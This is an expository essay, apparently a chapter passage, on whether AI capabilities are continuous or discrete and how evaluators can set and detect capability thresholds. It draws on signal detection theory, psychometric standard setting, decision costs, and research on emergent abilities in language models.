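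Signal detection theory assumes that there is always some evidence, which varies from trial to trial because of noise. A tone makes the evidence stronger on average. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds an adjustable criterion. If the criterion is strict and the observer relaxes it slightly, most of the extra "yes" answers are hits, because strong evidence usually comes from a real tone. If the criterion is already lenient, relaxing it further adds mostly false alarms. The plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate is therefore a curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

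The table compares the theories for an observer whose evidence averages one standard deviation higher with a tone than without one. The high-threshold prediction uses the value of p that matches the first row.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate predicted by high-threshold theory | Hit rate predicted by signal detection theory | Value of p calculated from the signal detection hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
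| 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

When experimenters collected such data, they found the curve, not the straight line. The National Academies' account treats this as one of the main reasons for rejecting high-threshold theory. The formula for p was a common way to correct for guessing, but in the last column of the table it more than doubles the observer's apparent sensitivity when only the criterion has changed. *Signal-detection methods in personality and perception* similarly objects that traditional thresholds mix what a person can sense with how willing the person is to report it.

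An evaluator could run this experiment on an AI system by giving a model some programs with security flaws and some without, varying how confident it must be before it reports a flaw, and plotting the results. If she used only flawed programs, she could not measure a false alarm rate, and a model that reported a flaw in every program would get a perfect score. The method works less well for tasks such as writing a working attack, which have no obvious equivalent of a false alarm.

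### What a good fit leaves open

The experiments on perception ruled out only one kind of threshold. In 1963 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a theory with only two sensory states, in which noise sometimes crosses the threshold even when there is no stimulus. It predicts two straight lines that meet at a corner, which can be hard to distinguish from a smooth curve when the data are noisy. Theories with more states can match a smooth curve even more closely.

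Someone who thinks capabilities are either present or absent can make the same reply about AI. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, ten for each of four binary skills, and the slip and guess probabilities are both 0.1. Systems with zero, one, two, three and four skills will average 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A continuous model can fit these totals perfectly because it can assign each system whatever ability matches its score, so the fit would not be evidence that ability is continuous.

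The answers to individual tasks are more informative. A system with two of the skills will solve about 90% of the tasks in two groups and 10% in the others. A continuous model that treats all 40 tasks as equally hard predicts about 50% in every group, so it fits badly. But if every system acquires the skills in the same order, a continuous model can treat the later skills' tasks as harder and give each group a very steep curve. The two views then predict nearly the same answers.

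Epoch AI's index can't show whether ability on a single task rises gradually or abruptly, because it uses total scores. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope of a benchmark's curve as reflecting how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. A benchmark made entirely of all-or-nothing tasks would therefore still have a gradual curve if the tasks' thresholds were spread out.

Ho and colleagues' statistical model fits real scores fairly well. They used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and the statistical model explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues say that capabilities can't be cleanly reduced to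 one number.

The scale also predicts models' "time horizons", which weren't used to build it. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues found that the scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. This is a good reason to use a continuous scale for forecasting, but it is weaker evidence that ability itself is continuous, since a count of many small binary skills might predict time horizons just as well.

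Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Truong and Koyejo discuss two explanations for this. One is that a common ability causes success on many tasks, and the other is that distinct skills form a network and reinforce one another. They mostly adopt the first explanation but allow that both may be partly right.

Repeated attempts at closely matched tasks would provide better evidence. A system with intermediate ability should succeed some of the time on each task, while a system that has some binary skills and lacks others should succeed almost always on some tasks and almost never on the rest. The competition mathematics results that Liu and colleagues analysed look more like the first pattern, because models credited with every required skill still failed about half the time. A finer list of skills might explain some of those failures, but each added skill makes it harder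 to test whether skills are binary.

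## The view that the threshold belongs to the decision

Somebody has to decide whether to release an AI model, restrict it or hold it back, and some people think a capability threshold is the level of ability at which the best choice changes. Such a threshold could exist whether ability is continuous or not. The pass mark in a driving test works in the same way. Learners improve gradually, but a licensing authority has to let some of them drive alone and refuse others, so it sets a pass mark. If the roads became more dangerous, the authority could raise the mark even though neither the test nor the learners' ability had changed.

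### Why the size of a gap has no fixed meaning

In August 2026, Lewis argued that no current measure puts AI capability on an interval scale, where equal numerical differences represent equal differences in capability. Epoch AI's index estimates capability by working backwards from benchmark scores, using a link function that converts the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into a score. The index looks like an interval scale because its numbers come from a formula, the logistic response curve, but that curve is only one possible link function, and a different one would change the distances between models.

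For example, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the usual logistic curve makes a rise from 50% to 59% a gain of 0.36 units of capability and a rise from 90% to 99% a gain of 2.4 units. If the link function is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two gains are equal. Ho and colleagues tried both. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%, so the data give little reason to prefer either spacing.

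Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since the models' ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with their index values. He is more worried by the assumption that benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. Researchers can avoid that assumption by using Mokken scaling, which assumes only that more able systems are more likely to succeed, but this method gives only the order of the systems.

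The shared curve matters because people design new benchmarks to separate the newest models. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Epoch AI's index shows faster progress from about the same time, and he suggests that the change in tests may explain some of the apparent acceleration, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. The formula can distinguish faster progress from steeper tests only if the benchmarks share a curve.

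The Rasch model, which gives every task the same slope, has a better claim to equal units. Lewis accepts that a carefully chosen set of benchmarks might fit it. The units would then measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but nobody knows how those odds relate to something such as general mathematical ability.

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) claims to have a scale with equal units and a true zero. His tasks ask a model to continue a sequence, such as a list of Mediterranean countries in clockwise order. He estimates each task's difficulty in bits. The estimate is higher when a small language model assigns a lower probability to the best description of the rule, and when the rule takes more steps to apply. Each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the rule. Twelve language models generally did worse on tasks with more bits, with a rank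 correlation of −0.79.

These units have a clearer meaning than most benchmark scores, but the size of an improvement still depends on whether it is measured in bits or in search steps. Going from 10 to 11 bits adds about a thousand steps, while going from 20 to 21 adds about a million. Bits also don't show how good a system must be at continuing sequences before it can break into a computer.

### What survives a change of scale

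Squaring the abilities of the four systems in the first example changed the sizes of the gaps but not which gap spanned the threshold. The same is true of any function f that preserves order, because a < T ≤ b exactly when f(a) < f(T) ≤ f(b).

Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, at a 50% success rate. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, but it is only about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight from one minute to Opus 4.5. Someone who had decided to restrict models with horizons of eight hours or more would restrict Opus 4.6 and not Opus 4.5, whichever scale they used.

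The argument fails if two measures put the systems in different orders. *Messier* (2026) describes a Rasch scale fitted to a separate collection of results from AI agents. Its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking in Epoch AI's index. A change of units alone would give a correlation of 1. If both sets of abilities are roughly normally distributed, about one pair of models in six would be in a different order in the two rankings. A decision-maker can therefore ignore the choice of units but still has to choose which ability to measure.

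### How reliable is reliable enough

Lewis contrasts tasks where any success is transformative, such as making scientific breakthroughs, with tasks where only near-perfect reliability is useful, such as controlling an aircraft. Suppose both tasks have a difficulty of 25 and a slope of 1, so their response curves are identical. A laboratory that would accept a 1% success rate needs a system with an ability of about 20.4, while an aircraft manufacturer that requires 99.99% needs an ability of about 34.2.

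A system with an ability of 30 succeeds 99.3% of the time. This is far more than the laboratory needs, but the manufacturer can't use a system that fails about once in 150 attempts. An improvement from 20 to 21 would matter only to the laboratory, and one from 34 to 35 only to the manufacturer.

The same is true if the skill is all or nothing. A system that has the skill but fails 10% of the time is good enough for the laboratory but useless to the manufacturer, so neither can decide whether to use it just by knowing that it has the skill.

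For dangerous capabilities, the required success rate depends partly on whether an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can make 300 attempts unnoticed may therefore benefit from a very unreliable system, while one who would be caught after the first failure needs a much more reliable system.

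### How examinations choose a pass mark

Examiners have long had to turn gradual differences into decisions. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), from the National Council on Measurement in Education, defines a passing score as the lowest score at which an examinee counts as competent or receives a licence. Examiners call the process of choosing this score standard setting.

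A common method for setting a cut score is named after the psychometrician William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Each judge on a panel imagines candidates who are only just competent and estimates what proportion of them would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is that judge's pass mark, and the average of these marks is the cut score. If three judges' pass marks on a 40-question test are 26, 30 and 34, the cut score is 30.

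Ricker treats the standard deviation of the judges' marks, which is 4 in this example, as the standard error of the cut score. The usual formula for the error of an average would give about 2.3. Either way, the judges are uncertain about where the line should be, and adding questions to the test won't fix that. In a common variant, the judges see one another's estimates and then revise their own.

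A panel could apply Angoff's method to AI by imagining a system that is only just dangerous. But examiners have usually taught or tested many borderline students, while nobody has comparable experience with borderline dangerous systems. AI systems also fail at some tasks that people find easy, so a judge's intuitions about people may be a poor guide.

Once there is a cut score, the test only has to sort people into those above and below it. *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2007) describes tests designed for this purpose, which can vary in length from person to person. In a 1980 book on item response theory, the psychometrician Frederic Lord explained that such tests should use the questions most informative at the cut score.

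For a logistic curve with slope a, the information that a question provides at a given level of ability is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of success at that level. With a slope of 1 and a cut at an ability of 25, a question with a difficulty of 25 provides 0.25 units of information and one with a difficulty of 28 provides only 0.045. An examiner would need more than five of the harder questions to learn as much as from one question at the cut.

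Many classification tests also use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. *A Comparison of Three Statistical Testing Procedures for Computerized Classification Testing* (Haring, 2014) notes that tests of this type select questions that are informative near the cut. *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing* (Eggen, 2008) applies the method to deciding whether a student has mastered something and extends it to three categories.

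The examiner picks one level of ability just below the cut and one just above it. After each answer, she calculates how much likelier the results so far would be at the higher level than at the lower one. She stops when this ratio is high enough to pass the candidate or low enough to fail them. *Advanced Pass Fail Decisions* (Thompson, 2010) calls the range between the two levels the indifference region, because the examiner doesn't mind how the test classifies someone inside it.

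*ConSol* (2025), which applies the method to language models' reasoning, gives the usual stopping points. If the examiner accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a candidate and a 10% risk of wrongly failing one, she stops when the ratio rises above 18 or falls below about 0.105.

Suppose the cut is 25, the indifference region runs from 24 to 26, and every task has a difficulty of 25 and a slope of 1. Each success multiplies the ratio by about 2.7 and each failure divides it by the same amount, so she stops as soon as the numbers of successes and failures differ by three. For a system with an ability of 24 or 26, she needs about six tasks on average and reaches the wrong verdict about 5% of the time. A fixed-length test that passed any system with more successes than failures would need about 11 tasks to be as accurate.

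No other sequential test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average at those two levels of ability. But this guarantee, like the calculation for the five items, holds only if the results are independent.

### What each mistake costs

Angoff's method relies on the judges' idea of competence. Decision theory offers a more explicit way to choose a threshold. Let p be the probability that a system has a dangerous capability, given its test results. Let F be the loss from a false alarm (declaring the capability present when it's absent), and let M be the loss from a miss.

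Declaring the capability present has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the capability is absent. Declaring it absent has an expected cost of p × M. The first cost is lower when

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the evaluator should declare the capability present when its probability exceeds 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%. In the earlier example of five items that test one skill, two correct answers gave a 4% probability of mastery, so two are enough at this lower threshold, while three are needed at 50%.

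Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful*, describe both kinds of mistake in AI evaluation. A missed capability could lead to a dangerous release. An overly strict evaluation could restrict a useful model for no reason, and people might then ignore the evaluation when it detected a real danger. F should therefore include the damage a false alarm does to the credibility of later warnings.

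The rule also shows why people with the same evidence might reasonably disagree. A developer bears much of the cost of a delay, while a successful attack mostly harms other people. Suppose a miss does society 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss. If the developer considered only its own losses, it would set the threshold at about 17% instead of 2%.

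Evaluators can often test further before deciding. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a miss carries a loss of 50, and a further test that would settle the question carries a loss of 0.2. If the probability that the capability is present is below 0.4%, declaring it absent has an expected loss of less than 0.2, so that is better than testing. If the probability is above 80%, declaring it present is better than testing for the same reason. In between, the evaluator should run the test. If no such test exists, she has to use the 2% threshold.

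### From a threat to a threshold

Few evaluators can reliably estimate the cost of a cyberattack. Gekker and colleagues recommend a more practical sequence, in which evaluators first identify the decision that the results will inform. They then describe the threat, work out which capabilities would make a critical difference to an attacker, and set the level at which each becomes dangerous. They can base that level on an unacceptable risk or on what attackers can already do without the system.

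Gekker and colleagues' main example is an official deciding whether to allow an AI system's release. She worries that software developers at power stations or other critical infrastructure might use the system to attack their employers. These people already know how to program and have access to the network, so she would learn little from testing the system for those abilities. The critical capability is moving from one computer to another inside the network. Gekker and colleagues suggest a working threshold of 10% for how often the system's code does this and causes damage.

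They set three requirements for such a threshold:

- Evaluators can measure it with reasonable ease.
- It corresponds closely to the threat, so there is a good reason to think that a system above it makes the harm more likely.
- Experts who look at the results can agree on whether the system has passed it.

Gekker and colleagues want any arguments about the threshold to happen while evaluators are designing the test. Otherwise, people who dislike a result can argue for a different threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, similarly recommends setting thresholds in advance and requires developers to report whether they did.

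Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* gives a simple rule for converting success rates into capability levels. Irregular is the new name of Pattern Labs, where Gekker and colleagues worked, so the paper isn't independent support for their approach. Evaluators group tasks by difficulty, run each task several times, and plot the success rate at each level. The system's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

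The choice of rate can determine which system looks more capable. The table shows two invented models, with straight lines between the measured points.

| Model | Success at difficulty levels 1 to 5 | Capability level at a 10% rate | Capability level at a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, 80%, 40%, 12%, 3% | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| B | 100%, 90%, 60%, 5%, 0% | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Model A is more capable under the 10% rule and model B under the 50% rule, so changing the rate can reverse the ranking of models. The 10% rule makes sense if attackers can try repeatedly, and the 50% rule might suit a threat where they get only a few attempts. Neither Irregular nor Gekker and colleagues derive the 10% figure from how harmful mistakes would be, and both offer it only as an example.

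Irregular also points out that attackers may be able to carry out the same threat with different combinations of capabilities. A system poses the threat if it meets all the requirements of at least one combination. The dangerous level of one skill can therefore depend on the others. A model that can only write deceptive emails can't attack a large company's network on its own, but the risk is very different if it also has a basic ability to exploit flaws and move through the network.

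### Whether cut scores are arbitrary

Critics of standard setting object that every method depends on human judgement. Different panels can choose different cut scores for the same examination, and a candidate one mark below the cut score hardly differs from one who just passes. A cut score for AI has the same weakness, and the cost rule only moves the judgement into the estimates of F and M.

The objection is right that nobody can discover the correct cut by studying the test. But a choice can depend on values and still have good reasons behind it, as a speed limit does. People can also agree on the cut while disagreeing about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the five-item example, the rule requires three correct answers whether a miss is as bad as a false alarm or 25 times as bad. An evaluator can try a range of plausible ratios and see whether the verdict changes. If it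 doesn't, nobody needs to settle the disagreement.

A harder problem for the decision view is that choosing a threshold doesn't make it detectable. An official may have excellent reasons for a danger threshold of 15, but she can't apply it with the 40-task test from the first example, which gives systems at 10 and 20 the same score. Only the test's design determines whether evaluators can detect a system crossing the threshold, though the consequences of a decision can determine where the threshold should be.

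### Gaps below the threshold

The decision view also seems to leave out useful warnings. If the danger threshold is 25, systems with abilities of 10 and 20 both fall below it, but a developer would want to know that its newest model was at 20. Gekker and colleagues recommend including some tests below the threshold for this reason.

A supporter of the view can reply that preparing safeguards is a separate decision. The cost rule gives this decision a lower threshold, because a false alarm would waste some preparation, which usually does less harm than holding back a finished model. A rise from 10 to 20 matters if it crosses the threshold for preparation.

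The reply works, but choosing that lower level may require the equal units that Lewis says are missing. Suppose safeguards take six months to build and the best models keep gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. The developer should then begin building them when its best model is about 7 points below the danger threshold. This assumes that the next 7 points will take as long as the last 7, so it depends on how the scale is spaced.

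Milestones avoid some of the difficulty. Evaluators can record when models first pass an easier test and then a harder one, and measure the delay in months, which are equal units. Lizka suggests dividing a critical capability into many fairly independent skills and counting the ones models have acquired. If models acquire the skills at scattered times, the count gives a rough idea of how close they are to the whole capability.

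Past delays may still be a poor guide to the next one. If the AND rule applies and the developer tests only the complete task, they may get no warning before a system acquires the last skill.

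## Whether sudden capabilities survive finer measurement

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known evidence that capabilities appear suddenly. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training used about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, at a model size of 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Scores then rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way, but at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

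Since the two families differ, the threshold can't be a fixed number of parameters. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which a later Google model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. This is consistent with the view that a capability is either present or absent, because a better-trained model might acquire the same skill at a smaller size.

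A more serious doubt is whether the rise was sudden. Wei and colleagues noticed that a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers could hide gradual progress. On six tasks they checked, small models assigned increasing probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because scores also rose suddenly on classification tasks.

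### How marking can make progress look sudden

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the marking. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the marker accepts only an exact match, then

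P(exact match) ≈ p^L

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance of an exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 adds about 4 percentage points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99, an increase less than half as large, adds 53 points. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises.

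To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that a model's prediction error for each token falls as a power of its number of parameters, N. With positive constants c and α, the formula becomes

P(exact match) ≈ exp(−L × (c/N)^α)

A longer answer moves this curve towards larger models. With α = 0.5, for example, a model needs 900 times as many parameters to give a 30-token answer as reliably as a one-token answer. But the curve keeps its shape on the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use for model size, so answer length, like difficulty in the continuous models described earlier, moves the threshold without making it sharper. The rise looks sudden because of the floor effect. A model with a 0.1% success rate will usually solve none of 100 problems.

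Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by asking four sizes of GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match scores rose sharply with size when the answers had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each one. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. When they scored exact matches again on many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance.

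"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the abilities on a hand-labelled list had appeared under either exact match or a rule that gave full marks if the model assigned its highest probability to the right option. That figure would mean little if most BIG-Bench tasks used those rules anyway. A better test is to keep the task and change the rule, as the paper does for LaMDA. The sudden rises disappeared when the all-or-nothing mark was replaced with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

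Finally, the researchers created sudden abilities on purpose. As small image networks grew, their error in reconstructing photographs fell smoothly. But when the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. They did much the same with networks that recognise handwritten characters, giving credit only when a network got several in a row right.

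These experiments show that the way answers are scored can produce a jump in results without a jump in the system's ability. They don't show that every reported jump arose this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that.

### Measuring success rates close to zero

Critics can object that a changed marking rule no longer measures what people wanted to know. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the original standard of success and measured it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model repeat a task until it passes a set number of times, usually once or twice. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. If a model first passes on its 20,000th attempt, the estimate is 0.005%, whereas a test with one attempt would almost certainly have recorded zero. The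 researchers stopped at about 100,000 attempts if a model hadn't passed.

The researchers trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. The tests included short programming problems and a BIG-Bench task that other researchers had cited as an emergent ability, in which the model names a film from a row of emoji. The smallest models succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate rose steadily with size, roughly following the curve from Schaeffer and colleagues' argument.

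An invented example shows how that curve can look like a jump. With α = 0.5, each fourfold increase in size takes the square root of the success rate. If the smallest model succeeds 0.001% of the time, the next four succeed about 0.3%, 6%, 24% and 49% of the time. An evaluator who gave each model 100 problems would probably record no successes for the first two models and conclude that the ability first appeared in the third.

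If progress is this regular, evaluators should be able to predict it. Using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues predicted that their largest model would solve 5.987% of the programming problems, and it solved 5.990%. This was their most accurate prediction. For the film task, the same method predicted 0.31%, about a fifth higher than the true figure of 0.26%. Both predictions covered a fairly small increase in model size, from 1.5 billion parameters to 2.4 billion.

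Eight other tasks required a model to pick up an unusual rule from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster at larger model sizes than the formula allows. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the start of the curve is unknown. The first five curves had no jumps, but extrapolating from the small models would have underestimated how well the large ones did.

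Hu and colleagues proved that a task with several steps, each following the formula, would produce growth that slows down, so the need for several steps can't explain the acceleration. They suggest instead that a model has more than one internal way of solving the task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. They call their test of this idea superficial, and it used only 20 questions per task.

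PassUntil is better evidence for the continuous view than a change of metric, because it measures gradual progress in the same behaviour that seemed to appear suddenly. But it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide any small improvement.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

The main evidence on the other side comes from those multiple-choice tests. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting its training text. A small model trained for a long time can have the same loss as a larger one trained more briefly. The researchers trained more than 30 models on the same text and found that models with equal loss did about equally well on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size.

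On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were harder: MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), a Chinese equivalent, C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the right answer began to rise at the same threshold as their accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve earlier. This doesn't by itself support Schaeffer and colleagues, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On four-option questions, a model that knows none of the answers averages 1.5 if it puts all its confidence in a random option, but 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. Before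 the threshold, Du and colleagues' models did no better than 0.75. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may also have come from becoming less overconfident.

A model just past the threshold, a loss of 2.2, does barely better than chance, and scores climb gradually from there. On a graph, the line is flat and then starts to slope upwards. This bend counts against the claim that all progress is smooth from the beginning, but it gives little support to the idea that crossing the threshold means mastering a task, because models past it can score anywhere between chance and excellent.

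The continuous metrics covered only the multiple-choice tests, so a method such as PassUntil might still find earlier progress on the word problems. The figure of 2.2 holds only for models trained on similar text split into tokens in the same way, so evaluators can't apply it to another developer's model. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) gives some support for the general pattern, reporting that one recall ability appeared in small experimental models at a loss of about 0.065 whatever their size, though the larger ones reached that loss after fewer training examples.

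### Training runs that split into groups

Most studies of model size train one model at each size, so they can't distinguish an effect of size from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models, varying only the random seed within each size. The seed determines a network's starting values and other chance elements of training. After the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly couldn't.

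The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Suppose it goes from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing all the models up to some size fail and all the larger ones succeed. The change could fall between any two neighboring sizes, depending on luck, while the average over many runs would rise smoothly. In this example, each system either has the ability or lacks it, but there is no particular size at which the ability appears.

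Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match marking had created the two groups. They rescored each answer by the model's error on its worst token, a continuous measure, and the groups remained. They also found a minimum number of layers, a kind of limit that changing the metric can't remove. No model with fewer than three layers (stages of processing) succeeded, and one-layer models failed at every width tested. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a similar example, a retrieval problem that a network can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers.

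The evidence from a real language model is harder to interpret. The researchers reset the final layers of the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, 80 times with different random values and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from a distribution with a single peak, confirmed the split at 10% on a continuous measure of error.

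However, the lower group was failing to give valid multiple-choice answers, and the upper group started at 25%, the score for guessing. The split was mostly between copies that had learned the answer format and copies that hadn't. An evaluator would still see an abrupt change in the test results, but it would be weak evidence about whether knowledge of law or chemistry comes in discrete units.

An experiment on grammar gives clearer evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. The skill looked all-or-nothing in the six-layer models, most of which applied the correct rule to every new sentence, while some applied the wrong rule to every sentence. It looked partial in the three-layer models, which formed a single group that got about 70% right.

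Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of such changes in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had saved copies throughout training, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that the model had already seen once. The probability a model gave to the right next token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies, which were typically 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came earlier on average in larger models and never came in some runs of the smaller ones.

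The jump coincided with a change in the attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use. The relevant heads had spread their attention almost evenly, but after the jump they picked out the earlier occurrence of the sequence. Baherwani and colleagues then copied the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the model from just before the jump, which restored most of the missing ability. A change in scoring could not have that effect, so the sudden appearance reflected a real change in the model.

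Each task, however, was a single prompt with a one-token answer. The researchers chose single prompts partly because the jump came at slightly different times for different prompts on the same task. A benchmark that averages over thousands of prompts would blur these jumps together, as the hypothesis of many small discrete skills predicts. A jump during training also does not necessarily produce a jump between released models. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue the sequence, so an evaluator who tested only finished models of those sizes would have seen no change.

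*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the models, the tasks and the metric in its definition of emergence. This seems right, because the word-problem, addition and grammar results would each look different if one of the three were changed.

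### Testing for categories directly

Statisticians can test whether results come from separate categories or from a continuum. The simplest way is to fit both kinds of model and see which predicts the results better. Suppose many AI systems each attempt ten closely matched tasks. In the category model, half the systems have the skill and succeed 90% of the time, and the others succeed 10% of the time. In the continuum model, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally common.

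| Tasks solved, of 10 | Probability with two categories | Probability on a continuum | Which account the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.4% | 9.1% | two categories, by 1.9 to 1 |
| 9 | 19.4% | 9.1% | two categories, by 2.1 to 1 |
| 8 | 9.7% | 9.1% | two categories, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 7 | 2.9% | 9.1% | continuum, by 3.2 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 9.1% | continuum, by 16 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.15% | 9.1% | continuum, by 61 to 1 |

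Systems with mid-range scores are the most informative about whether a capability appears suddenly. One system that solves five tasks is more informative than five systems that each solve nine, so a study that leaves out mid-range systems can't settle the question.

Analysts must estimate the success rates, and a model with more categories will always fit at least as well as one with fewer. They therefore penalise each additional category or check how well each model predicts answers they held back. The categorical view gains support if two categories predict new answers as well as a continuous scale does. If the analyst needs six categories that simply run from worse to better, a continuous scale is the more natural description.

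Psychologists developed another approach, taxometrics, to find out whether conditions such as depression are distinct categories or the far end of normal variation. Paul Meehl, who started this work, called a real category a taxon. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* explains that a taxon has its own boundaries, whereas a threshold on a continuous trait has to be set by convention. The disagreement about where a capability threshold lies is similar.

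One taxometric procedure uses two tests of the same skill. The analyst ranks systems by the first test, splits the ranking at some point, and compares the average scores of the upper and lower parts on the second. Suppose half the systems have the skill and score about 90%, while the rest score about 10%. A split in the middle gives a difference of 80 points. If the upper part is only the top quarter, the difference falls to 53 points, because the lower part now includes some systems with the skill. A graph of the difference therefore peaks at the boundary between systems with the skill and those without it. If ability follows a bell curve, the graph has no such peak, and the difference is about 6% larger for the top quarter than for a split in the middle.

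Real data can produce misleading peaks, so analysts now also simulate categorical and continuous data that resemble their own and check which produces a graph closer to the real one. They summarise the comparison in an index from 0 to 1, where low values support a continuum and 0.5 is inconclusive. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, for example, reports an average of about 0.32 and concludes that lack of empathy and guilt is a matter of degree.

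Taxometric studies have found fewer categories as the methods have improved. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012) reviewed 311 findings, of which 38.9% favoured categories, and the share was much lower in recent work. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) examined 317 findings from studies that had used the simulation index. Those favouring a continuum outnumbered those favouring a category by five to one. Studies that used the index were 4.88 times as likely to find a continuum as those that didn't, after allowing for differences in subject. Haslam and colleagues infer that many of the earlier categories were spurious.

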